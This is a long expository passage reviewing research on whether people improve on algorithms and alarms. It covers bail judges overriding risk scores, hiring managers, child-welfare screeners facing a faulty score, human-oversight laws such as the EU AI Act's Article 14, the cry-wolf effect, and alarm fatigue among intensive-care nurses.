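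The newer evidence changes some of the older findings. In the 2024 meta-analysis, it made no significant difference whether the AI explained its answers, the participants were crowdworkers, or people and AI divided the work. In the 2026 one, people gained more from AI that explained its answers, and crowdworkers gained less than others. When people and AI handled different parts of a task, they improved more on the human alone and also did better relative to the better of the two. These are comparisons between different experiments, and there are so many that some of the differences may be due to chance. They fit the theory, though, since dividing the work spares people from deciding case by case whether to trust the AI or themselves.

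Explanations may help only people who can find out whether the AI was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reexamined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most experiments never told participants the correct answers. Human–AI pairs tended to outperform their better member when participants got both explanations and feedback, but to do worse than that member when participants got explanations without feedback. The paper calls this evidence tentative because none of the experiments had deliberately varied feedback.

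People seem to need feedback, because their own impression of whether a machine helps can be badly wrong. In a randomized trial cited by Margondai and colleagues, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools from early 2025. Afterwards, they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. A clerk who never learns which payments were fraudulent is in a similar position, and could overrule a better system for years without noticing that this led to worse decisions.

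## Do officials who can override an algorithm improve on it?

When a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court. Researchers who study whether judges, managers or social workers improve on an algorithm have to deal with such missing outcomes, unlike laboratory researchers, who know the right answer to every question they set.

### The missing outcomes

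Suppose a bail judge released 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them (15%) missed a court date or committed another offence. An algorithm would also have released 80: 70 of the people the judge released and 10 whom the judge kept in jail. Of the 70, 10 missed a court date or committed another offence. The algorithm's rate would therefore have been between 12.5%, if none of the other 10 would have done so, and 25%, if all of them would have. Because those 10 were in jail, the court's records can't show whether the algorithm is better than the judge or much worse.

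Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. Employers face it because they don't see how rejected applicants would have performed, and child protection agencies face it because they don't investigate every report. The payments company faces it too if it never finds out which blocked payments were genuine.

One approach is to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same records. That assumption is wrong if judges jail people for good reasons that the records omit. Another approach is to calculate the best and worst cases, as in the example, but the range is often too wide to be useful. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tried this with the decisions of 62 bail judges and found that anywhere from 0% to 98% of the judges might be worse than the algorithm.

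A more informative method compares strict and lenient officials. If courts assign cases to judges at random, strict and lenient judges see similar mixes of defendants. Researchers can then use the outcomes of the people lenient judges release to estimate what similar people jailed by strict judges would have done if released.

### Bail judges and a risk score

Angelova and colleagues applied this method to 37,855 cases from a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Under the law there, bail judges were supposed to release most defendants and consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended. A simple algorithm added up points for factors such as age, earlier convictions and current charges, and recommended release for about 84% of defendants. The judges saw the recommendation but could ignore it. They jailed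 12% of the defendants it would have released and released 54% of those it would have jailed.

A judge may depart from the recommendations because she ranks defendants differently, or only because she is stricter or more lenient than the people who set the algorithm's cut-off. How much misconduct is worth risking to keep people out of jail is a question of values, like the ratio of L to V in the payments example, so the researchers don't count strictness as an error. They compare each judge with a version of the algorithm that releases the same share of defendants. If a judge releases 90%, the algorithm releases the 90% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who differs from the algorithm only in strictness will have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm among the people released. Any gap shows whether the judge or the algorithm is better at telling risky defendants from safe ones.

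Estimating the algorithm's misconduct rate at a given cut-off takes three steps:

1. Take all the defendants whose risk scores are below the cut-off, whatever the judges decided about them.
2. For each judge, calculate what share of these defendants the judge released, and what share of the released ones committed misconduct.
3. Draw a line through the 62 points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. Its height there estimates how often the whole group would have committed misconduct, including the people whom the judges jailed.

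The court staffs its bail hearings in rotating shifts, so which judge a defendant gets depends on little more than the time of arrest, which the researchers adjust for. The line gives a misconduct rate of 13.8% for the defendants the algorithm would release and 14.7% for all defendants.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Averaged over all the judges, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. About 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The 90% estimate has a standard error of about 6 points, so the share of judges who beat the algorithm could plausibly range from almost none to about one in five. The 69% estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points.

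Angelova and colleagues calculate that automatic decisions would prevent about 300 cases of misconduct a year without jailing more people. They also point out that the defendants whom the judges released had a misconduct rate of 15.9%, while releasing everyone would give a rate of 14.7%. This second claim is less certain, because the difference is only slightly larger than the standard error of the 14.7% estimate. Releasing everyone would also increase the number of cases from about 13 to about 15 per 100 defendants, because the judges release only 83 of every 100.

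The researchers also allowed for the possibility that the judges were pursuing some other goal, such as preventing violent crime even if more defendants missed court dates. The results are similar when they count only violent crimes. When they weight each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of the judges do worse than the algorithm. 95% do worse than a more sophisticated algorithm that used the same records.

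The algorithm may still have been weak. A review in *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), reports that studies of six pretrial risk tools found AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who goes on to commit misconduct has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. In the bell-curve model used earlier, such tools would be right only 60% to 67% of the time if both kinds of defendant were equally common. A judge with some independent information should easily improve on that. Two independent judges who are each right 64% of the time could reach 69% by pooling their confidence.

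### What set the better judges apart

Angelova and colleagues separated the judges who were very likely to be worse than the algorithm from the rest, whom they call high-skill. The label is generous, since it includes judges with an 80% chance of being worse than the algorithm. As a group, though, the high-skill judges had a misconduct rate 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the other judges' rate was 3.5 points above it.

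Sorting judges by their results will always make one group look better, even if the difference is luck. The researchers therefore split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and used the earlier half to predict the later one. When they predicted that a judge's misconduct rate would be one point worse than the algorithm's, it was 0.69 points worse on average, so most of the difference lasted.

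The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar records. The groups also had similar experience, political affiliations and demographics. Former police officers were less likely to be in the high-skill group, but this may be chance, because the researchers tested several characteristics and the result was only just significant.

To find where the difference between high-skill and low-skill judges came from, the researchers trained a model for each group to predict its decisions from the facts that the algorithm also used. The two models led to almost the same misconduct rates, both slightly worse than the algorithm's. The high-skill judges did better than their model and the low-skill judges did worse than theirs, so responding to something outside those facts helped the first group and hurt the second.

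The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. The reports contained details that the algorithm ignored. Low-skill judges were more likely to jail defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though these were weak predictors of misconduct. They gave too little weight to warnings that predicted misconduct, such as a threat to a witness. They also set money bail 9.9 percentage points more often than high-skill judges, who more often required supervision or drug treatment.

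Low-skill judges also reacted to unrelated cases. After one of them handled the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, that judge's release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts. High-skill judges showed no such change. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the low-skill judges put more weight on race, and the high-skill judges put more on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

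These findings suggest that courts could add the better judges' knowledge to the algorithm, and that other judges could learn it if courts told them which of the defendants they released went on to commit misconduct. A court can't just let only the best tenth of its judges override the algorithm, because the estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify them reliably.

### Managers and a hiring test

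Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies hiring for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call centre work. The companies struggled to keep workers, half of whom left within 99 days, often after weeks of paid training. A testing company gave each applicant a green, yellow or red score. Managers saw the scores but could hire whomever they liked. Workers stayed about 25% longer after the companies introduced the test.

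Some managers followed the test much more closely than others. For each hire, the researchers counted one exception for every applicant with a better score who was not hired, then divided the total by the highest number possible. Suppose a manager has 10 green, 5 yellow and 5 red applicants and hires three greens and a yellow. The yellow was chosen ahead of 7 greens, which makes 7 exceptions. The highest number possible is 60, from hiring four reds, so the exception rate is 12%. The average rate was 22%.

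Managers who overruled the hiring test more often, by one standard deviation, hired people who stayed about 6% less time, compared with managers at the same location who had similar applicants. If managers had overruled the test only when they had useful information it didn't capture, those who did so more often should have hired better workers.

Here, too, nobody can see how rejected applicants would have done, but some applicants whom a manager passed over were hired at the same place a month or more later. Greens passed over for a red applicant stayed 14% longer than the red applicant, and yellows passed over for a red stayed 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

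The researchers could measure output per hour for about a quarter of the workers, and they found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired faster workers. This is evidence against the possibility that these managers were choosing less loyal but more productive workers.

The evidence is weaker than in the bail study because the managers' habits did not vary at random. The data also don't include job offers, so a yellow applicant hired after every green applicant had declined looks like an exception. The pattern held in cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where green applicants are less likely to have all declined. Hoffman and colleagues warn that managers may have more useful knowledge when the job is complex or when they will supervise the person they hire.

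### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

When someone calls the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a screener decides whether a social worker should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave screeners a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20, based on the chance that a child will later enter foster care or that someone will report the family again. If the score for foster care is 18 or more, a screener needs a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

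For some time, the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros for some facts about the family, so screeners sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the screeners saw and did.

Screeners caught many of the scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation if the true score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. Cases whose true score was at the top of the scale were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score the screener saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low. Among the investigated families in the 11 to 15 band, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

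Screeners were worse at catching scores that were too high. They ordered an investigation in 66% of the cases the tool marked as needing one, and in 57% of those it marked by mistake.

Screeners who ignored the score would produce much the same pattern, because their own impression of a family would match the true score better than a faulty score would. But the county's screeners did pay some attention to the score. Before the county introduced the tool, they sent for investigation 58% of the cases that would have been in the highest-scoring group. Afterwards, they sent 71%.

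These results look much better for human judgement than those for bail judges and managers, partly because the screeners had an easier task. They had to notice when a broken algorithm was wrong, not beat a working one. They heard the call and could look up the family's history in the same records that the tool had misread. The fault did not affect those records, so any errors the screeners made had little to do with the tool's. The bail judges had one short report that contained most of what the algorithm used. The screeners had also learned to do the job before there was a score.

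The study can't show whether the screeners would have beaten a properly working tool, because the true score is only a prediction and nobody investigated the families the screeners passed over. De-Arteaga and colleagues also wonder whether screeners trained after the tool arrived would have done as well.

### When is an override worth a loss of accuracy?

The child-welfare study suggests that an override can be useful when a system breaks down, but it can also lower accuracy when the system is working. Suppose the payments system sometimes breaks down and then gets only half of its answers right. If the clerk accepts and rejects its answers at the rates found in the datasets of *Beyond AI advice*, the clerk raises accuracy from 50% to about 75% during a breakdown, but lowers it from 95% to about 86% the rest of the time. The override then improves overall accuracy only if more than about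 27% of payments are processed during breakdowns. The child-welfare screeners were probably better than this at recognizing errors, but a company can also look for such faults directly, by regularly comparing the data the system used with the original records.

An official may also have aims that the algorithm doesn't measure. The screeners had to consider, for example, whether the county had recently investigated the family, so departing from the score was not necessarily a mistake. Sentencing judges can weigh punishment and deterrence as well as risk. This defence doesn't work for the bail judges, because the law gave them a single aim and most of them did worse at it than the algorithm.

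Overrides don't clearly make decisions fairer either. In the bail study, about a third of the judges treated white and non-white defendants with the same risk more equally than the algorithm did, and these judges tended to be the more accurate ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that screeners followed the tool more readily for one race than another. But they cite a Kentucky study in which judges overrode recommendations of low or moderate risk more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

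Giving officials more discretion also makes a person's treatment depend more on who decides the case. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. A single magistrate treated two similar cases alike about 76% of the time, while two different magistrates did so about 55% of the time.

Manchanda and colleagues nevertheless argue that people must always be able to appeal to a human. Between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's decisions didn't fit any good simple rule for that magistrate's behaviour. The researchers read the files for a sample of these, and every one involved a data error, charges in another county or details the database didn't record. The study doesn't measure outcomes, so it can't show that the magistrates were right to depart from their habits. But a defendant whose record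 is wrong has a strong claim to a correction, even if allowing corrections makes decisions slightly less accurate on average. That claim supports a hearing for people who can point to such an error, but not letting officials override the algorithm at their own discretion.

People also want someone to be responsible for a decision, and an algorithm can change how responsible an official feels. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, apparently because they changed the consequences of certain decisions for the judge. Judges probably risk less blame when they follow a lenient recommendation, since they can point to it if the defendant commits a crime.

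### Laws that require an override

Many laws nevertheless treat a human's power to override as a safeguard in itself. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts important decisions made "solely" by automated means. Canada requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems, and Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of important decisions that involve facial recognition.

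Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to override it, understand its limits and stay aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much. The uses the Act classes as high-risk include selecting job applicants. These requirements were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until at least December 2027. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure whether overrides make the decisions better.

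Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and found that they rarely cite evidence that people can provide the oversight required. He argues that this omission is fundamental, and says most research suggests that people can't. As a result, the rules can make matters worse. An agency can adopt a bad algorithm on the grounds that a person has the last word, and then blame that person, often a low-level employee, when things go wrong.

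The child-welfare study is the best evidence against Green's view of what people can do. De-Arteaga and colleagues concluded from it that designers should help people find and correct an algorithm's mistakes, because errors will always occur. The best bail judges also had this skill, though most of their colleagues did not. Another reply to Green is that a power to override protects people's rights whether or not it improves the average decision. The Harris County files support this only if officials use the power for people whose circumstances the data miss, and Article 14 does not ensure that they do.

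Green would keep human oversight and allow algorithms, but he proposes that an agency should have to publish evidence that the algorithm suits the task and that the people overseeing it improve the results. The agency could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved that evidence. Allegheny County could have offered some evidence of this kind for its screeners. The mid-Atlantic city began giving its bail judges risk scores in the mid-2000s, but the comparison showing that most of the judges did worse than the algorithm wasn't published until 2023.

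## Why do people stop responding to alarms that are often false?

Bail judges and managers override an algorithm by choosing something other than what it recommends, but people can also override a system by doing nothing. A flag from the payments system blocks a payment by itself, while a collision warning or a fraud alert on a clerk's screen has no effect unless somebody responds. People respond less when many alarms are false, and many usually are, even if the system is accurate.

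### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose that 1% of payments are bad, and that the system judges 95% of both good and bad payments correctly and raises an alarm for each one it judges bad. In 10,000 payments, it catches 95 of the 100 bad ones and raises 495 false alarms on the 9,900 good ones. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, are true. If one payment in 1,000 were bad, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be true.

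There are so many false alarms because there are so many good payments. For half of its alarms to be true at a 1% base rate, the system would have to catch the same 95 frauds while flagging fewer than 1% of good payments, a fifth of its current rate. Payments that raise no alarm are almost always good, with only 5 bad ones among 9,410.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, used this arithmetic to design experiments. In every condition, their simulated alarm went off for 80% of faulty products and 40% of sound ones. They varied the share of alarms that were true from 10% to 90% by changing only the share of faulty products, from about 5% to about 82%.

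Designers often deliberately choose settings that produce more false alarms. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) describes a fail-safe approach, in which engineers set the threshold very low so that the system misses as few critical events as possible. The stricter version of the payments system, which catches 99 of the 100 frauds but flags 17% of good payments, would raise almost 1,760 alarms, about one in 18 of them true. It would raise about 290 extra false alarms for each of the four extra frauds it catches.

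### The cry-wolf effect

Psychologists call a slower or rarer response to alarms after false ones the cry-wolf effect. Shlomo Breznitz studied it in the laboratory for his book *Cry Wolf* (1984). In one set-up, participants received several warnings over three minutes that a shock was coming, and they could protect themselves at any point before it. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz wanted to know how false alarms affect people's fear as well as their actions, and whether explaining the cause of a false alarm could restore a warning's credibility.

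In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarm sounds from civilian aircraft cockpits. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. The rest followed an all-or-none strategy.

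False alarms also slow people's responses. Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment by Getty and others in which people responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, but slowly when only 25% were.

### What matching costs

Responding to 75% of alarms when 75% of them are true is probability matching, the same habit that leads people to follow a 93% accurate aid only 93% of the time. It causes unnecessary errors, even though it looks sensible.

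A student with no other information can't tell a true alarm from a false one, so the 75% of alarms the student answers are in effect a random selection. The student is right when answering a true alarm (0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of alarms) or ignoring a false one (0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25%), for a total of 62.5%. A student who answered every alarm would be right 75% of the time.

| Share of alarms that are true | Answer all | Answer none | Match |
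|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 16% | 84% | 73% |
| 25% | 25% | 75% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 75% | 25% | 62.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 82% |

When v, the share of alarms that are true, is above 50%, matching lowers accuracy by (1 − v)(2v − 1) compared with answering every alarm. This loss is greatest when v is 75%, and matching loses just as much compared with answering no alarms when v is 25%. Two of the three conditions that Bliss and colleagues tested were therefore those in which matching lowers accuracy most. At 50%, matching doesn't lower accuracy, because every strategy is right half the time.

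### When is it rational to ignore alarms?

If a missed emergency is as bad as a needless response and fewer than half of alarms are true, the best strategy is to ignore every alarm. At a 1% base rate, a clerk who ignores all the payments system's alarms will be right about 84% of the time.

Many people stop responding to alarms that are often false when the consequences are clear. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 56 students played operators in a chemical plant. They handled an ordering task while an alarm system checked the quality of the product. They gained two points for each correct response to the system and lost two for each wrong one. Before starting, they practised with feedback and saw a table of the system's errors.

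When 10% of alarms were true, the students answered about 16% of them, and when 70% or 90% were true, they answered almost all. The averages at the lower levels combine several strategies, although they look like matching. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, 16 answered some, and 3 answered practically all. Those who answered some usually answered more than matching would require. For example, when half of the alarms were true, they answered 66%.

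Matching was much less common here than in the experiment by Bliss and colleagues, perhaps because the students knew exactly how reliable the alarms were and the penalty for each mistake. Ignoring false alarms also left more time for other work, and students with unreliable alarms completed more orders.

The conclusion can change if missing a fraud costs more than answering a false alarm. As with the veto, the losses prevented have to outweigh the cost of acting needlessly. When 16% of alarms are true, there are 5.2 false alarms for every true one, so the clerk should answer if a fraud costs more than 5.2 times as much as a false alarm. Unequal costs still don't justify matching, because a clerk with no other information can't tell the alarms apart, so either all of them are worth answering or none are.

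A false alarm takes up the clerk's time, while the company usually bears the loss from a fraud. A clerk judged on how many payments they process may therefore have good reason to ignore alarms that the company needs someone to answer.

Manzey and colleagues recommend that organisations not leave the decision to the operator in such cases. If missing an emergency is much worse than a false alarm, operators should be required to respond every time, as airline pilots are when a system warns them of a collision with another aircraft. If more than half of the alarms are true, Manzey and colleagues would automate the response, because people answer nearly all of those alarms anyway.

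### Alarms that people can check

Clerks can often check an alarm before answering or ignoring it, for instance by calling the customer. Manzey and colleagues studied this option in a second experiment with 80 students. Checking took about eight seconds, during which the students could not work on their orders, but it always revealed whether the alarm was true.

In the study by Manzey and colleagues, the students checked most of their alarms even when nine in ten were false, and nobody ignored more than 90% of them, so the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. The researchers had expected people to check most when half of the alarms were true, since that is when they are least certain. Because the students checked unreliable alarms more often, they made better decisions about them. They were right for 98% of alarms when only 10% were true, and for 82% when 70% were true and they more often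 acted without checking.

The checks took time away from other work. Students whose alarms were true half the time or less completed an average of 61 orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment. By a rough estimate from the experiment's pay rates, checking an alarm when 10% were true earned an average of 0.4 points more than ignoring it, but eight seconds of ordering earned about one point. For the checks to break even, about 30% of alarms would have had to be true.

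The students accepted a 10% risk of responding to a false alarm but not a 10% risk of missing a faulty product, although they lost two points for either error. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the story about a chemical plant may have made misses seem worse, or that people feel worse about a mistake they made by ignoring a warning.

In a third experiment, lengthening the check to about 14 seconds reduced checking only slightly. But when students in a fourth experiment had an additional task, they ignored most of the alarms that were true only 10% of the time. So a company that relies on clerks to check alarms has to give them enough time to do it. The same problem arises in studies of hospital alarms, where the stakes are much higher.

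### Relying on silence

An alarm system also gives people information when it is silent. Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means not taking precautions while it is silent. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler's *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* summarises his analysis. People should decide whether to act on an alarm based on the share of alarms that are true, and whether to relax during silence based on the share of silences that are safe. False alarms should therefore affect only compliance, and misses should affect only reliance.

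*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students who had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick while watching for failures on a gauge that was hard to read. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had alarms that were right in 48 of 80 trials, but one alarm's errors were all false alarms and the other's were all misses.

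Misses made the students rely less on silence but did not make them less willing to answer alarms, as Meyer's analysis implies. But false alarms affected both. Students with the false-alarm system detected failures less accurately than students with no alarm. They also did worse at the joystick task before any alarm had sounded, with an average error of 243, compared with 98 for students with a perfect alarm and 131 for those with none. They seem to have been watching the gauge during silences, although their alarm never missed a failure.

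Some of this watching may have been useful preparation. Since 44% of their alarms were false, the students had to read the gauge to check whether an alarm was true, which was faster if they already knew its approximate position. But Wiczorek and colleagues found a similar effect in a task without this complication.

In their experiment, 60 students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images. Before each image, a red or green signal indicated whether to expect the digit. When red signals were right 90% of the time, students gave them about the same weight whether green signals were right 75% or 95% of the time. But green signals that were right 90% of the time influenced students when red signals were right 95% of the time, but not when red signals were right 75% of the time.

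One explanation for this asymmetry is that people notice false alarms more easily than misses. It doesn't fit this experiment well, because a signal appeared before every image and the students learned after every answer whether they had been right. Another possibility is that people fear misses more, so any sign of unreliability makes them more careful when the alarm is silent. In all four groups, the students distinguished the images less well than they would have by following the signals.

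The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues didn't show this spillover. All the students relied on the system's green lights as long as these were right at least 86% of the time, regardless of the number of false alarms. But when students could check, they were very sensitive to misses. In the second experiment, they checked almost none of the green lights when 98% were right, and about 40% when 93% were.

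This watchfulness can make people worse at their other work. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, tested alarms that caught between 69% and 94% of failures and never gave false alarms. In every group, students with the alarm detected more failures than students without it. But those with the least reliable alarm had to watch the gauges more, and did worse on another task. Onnasch and colleagues also cite Wickens and Dixon's review of 22 studies, which found that alarms less than about 70% reliable were worse than no alarm.

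A very good alarm has the opposite effect. In an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo, also cited by Onnasch and colleagues, people noticed fewer of the failures that the alarm missed when the alarm was more reliable. Wickens and Dixon found that people and alarms together still detect more failures when the alarm is better, but a company can't assume its clerks will catch the failures its system misses at the same rate as they caught failures before they had the system.

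### When response doesn't follow reliability

Experiments with drivers give less consistent results. In several simulator studies, drivers braked sooner with collision warnings that gave many false alarms than with no warnings. In others, drivers responded about equally often to warnings with different false alarm rates. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, review these studies and report one in which false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore an oversensitive system were less affected when it failed to warn them of real danger.

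In Song and Wolfe's experiments, false alarms could make warnings useless, but the harm was not proportional to the number of false alarms. In the first experiment, 46 drivers watched short dashcam videos, each of which contained a hazard. Beeps around the time the hazard appeared helped them locate it sooner, even though one hazard in five came without a beep. In the second experiment, with 48 other drivers, only half of the videos contained a hazard and some beeps were false. The beeps had no measurable benefit when there was a hazard, whether they were right 80% or 50% of the time. If the drivers had matched their response to reliability, the more reliable warnings should have helped more.

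The experiments also differed in how common hazards were, so false alarms may not be the whole explanation. The task was easy too, and drivers found about 93% of the hazards, which left little room for a warning to help. Song and Wolfe suggest that the number of false alarms may matter as well as the share of alarms that are false. Their drivers heard at least 20 false alarms, while those in several of the simulator studies heard eight or fewer. If Song and Wolfe are right, a system that screens more cases may lose its users' attention sooner, even if the share of false alarms is the same.

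A single false alarm can make people slower to respond to the next alarm if it comes first. Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, had 80 people drive in a simulator that warned them three times of an ambulance or police car approaching from behind. One of the warnings was false. Drivers whose first warning was true delayed the emergency vehicle by 1.6 seconds on average. Those whose first warning was false delayed the next vehicle, which was real, by 8.5 seconds. By the third warning, when both groups had received one true and one false, the delays were 3.6 and 4.0 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. People who judge a warning by its record would behave roughly this way, since both groups had by then seen the same record.

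Song and Wolfe cite evidence that false warnings lose less credibility when drivers can see why the system reacted. For example, a driver who knew that an ambulance warning was false because the ambulance had turned off the road would have little reason to distrust the next one. Similarly, a company could tell its clerks what made a payment look suspicious.

Feedback can help people use an accurate alarm, but it doesn't always stop them from relying on one that is less accurate than they are. Wiczorek and Meyer designed a quality-control task that people could do with about 80% accuracy unaided. They then gave 80 students an alarm that was right either 90% or 70% of the time. Without feedback, the students relied too little on the better alarm. Telling them after each decision whether they had been right increased their trust in it and improved their results. Students with the worse alarm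 would have done better to ignore it, but it influenced their decisions with or without feedback.

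## How much harm does alarm fatigue do at work?

In the laboratory, a student who ignored a true alarm lost a couple of points. Nurses in intensive care hear far more alarms, and much more is at stake if they ignore them. A monitor beside each bed tracks the patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen. It sounds an alarm when a reading crosses a limit or its software detects an abnormal heart rhythm. Researchers have counted these alarms carefully, but they know much less about how many patients are harmed because nurses stop responding.

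### How many alarms need no action?

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from 77 intensive care beds at a San Francisco hospital during March 2013 for *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. A nurse looking after two patients for a 12-hour shift would hear about 187 alarms from those two beds.

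A few patients cause a large share of the alarms. One patient with a lasting irregular heartbeat set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. The patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, and the alarm limit was 130. Drew and colleagues point out that the nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and turned the irregular-heartbeat alarm into a silent message.

Writers on alarm fatigue often claim that 72% to 99% of alarms are false, as *Degree of Alarm Fatigue and Mental Workload of Hospital Nurses* does for intensive care. Other publications give different ranges: 80% to 99% in Fernandes, Miles and Lucena's *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (2020), 85% to 99% in *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, and 86% to 99.5% in Sowan, Staggers and colleagues' *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*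 (2021). *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* attributes the 72% to a single study. The range therefore seems to combine the lowest and highest results of separate studies, and it does not show the rate at a typical hospital.

The word "false" also causes confusion, because an alarm can be correct and still need no action. A child's heart rate may really pass the limit for a few seconds while the child is crying. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 40 patients in a children's hospital and used the recordings to judge whether each alarm was correct and whether it needed action.

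| | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms that described the patient correctly | 75.6% | 38.9% |
| Alarms that needed action | 12.9% | 1.0% |

In intensive care, 24% of the alarms were false and 87% needed no action. On the ward, 61% were false and 99% needed no action. When choosing whom to study, the researchers favored patients whose monitors had been sounding often, so these percentages might be lower for a typical patient.

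*Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, by Paine, Goel and colleagues, covers 24 studies of alarms and response times, nearly all from single hospitals. The share of alarms that needed action ranged from under 1% to 26% in adult intensive care, from 3% to 13% in children's intensive care, and from 20% to 36% on adult wards. If the claim of 72% to 99% refers to alarms that need no action, it is about right for intensive care but too high for adult wards. The filmed children's unit contradicts it as a claim about false alarms.

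Drew and colleagues had four nurse scientists check 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms, and 88.8% were false. One patient set off 45% of all the alarms, because the heart's electrical signal was weak in most of the wires attached to the patient's body. But even if every alarm from this patient was false, about 80% of the others were too. The false-alarm rate ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, the most chaotic rhythm, to 97% for an abnormally slow rhythm.

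Very few of the true alarms called for treatment. Of 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal, 502 were true. One patient, whose implanted device ended each episode by itself, accounted for 334 of those. Among the other patients, only 12 episodes lasted the 30 seconds after which guidelines recommend drug treatment. These 12 came from six patients, five of whom died. Three of those five had do-not-resuscitate or similar orders. A nurse who ignored every one of these alarms would be right more than 99% of the time, but could miss an episode that needed treatment, and the patient could die.

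### Do nurses respond more slowly?

In one of the 13 studies that Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of nurses reported that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 intensive care nurses in China for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*. One had seen colleagues switch off blood pressure monitoring so that no alarm would sound even if the pressure collapsed. Others recalled that, as beginners, they had stopped whatever they were doing to respond to each alarm.

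These accounts are good evidence that dangerous habits exist. They can't show how common the habits are, because Bråberg and colleagues included studies of any quality and Zhu and colleagues recruited some nurses through other participants. They also can't show that fewer alarms would end the habits, because a nurse who is short of time might silence alarms however few there were.

Response times are firmer evidence. Bonafide and colleagues measured how long a nurse took to enter the room, or look in through a door or window, after an alarm that might signal a serious problem sounded with no clinician in the room. The median time was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward. Nurses took longer if the patient's monitor had produced 30 to 79 needless alarms in the previous two hours than if it had produced fewer, and longer still after 80 or more.

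The cry-wolf effect would produce this pattern, but a nurse whose patient sets off 80 alarms in two hours probably also has more to do. The sample of 36 nurses was too small for the researchers to adjust for workload. The hospital's system made things worse by texting nurses only the room number and the word "monitor", so a nurse at the other end of the ward couldn't tell whether the child's heart had stopped or a sensor had slipped.

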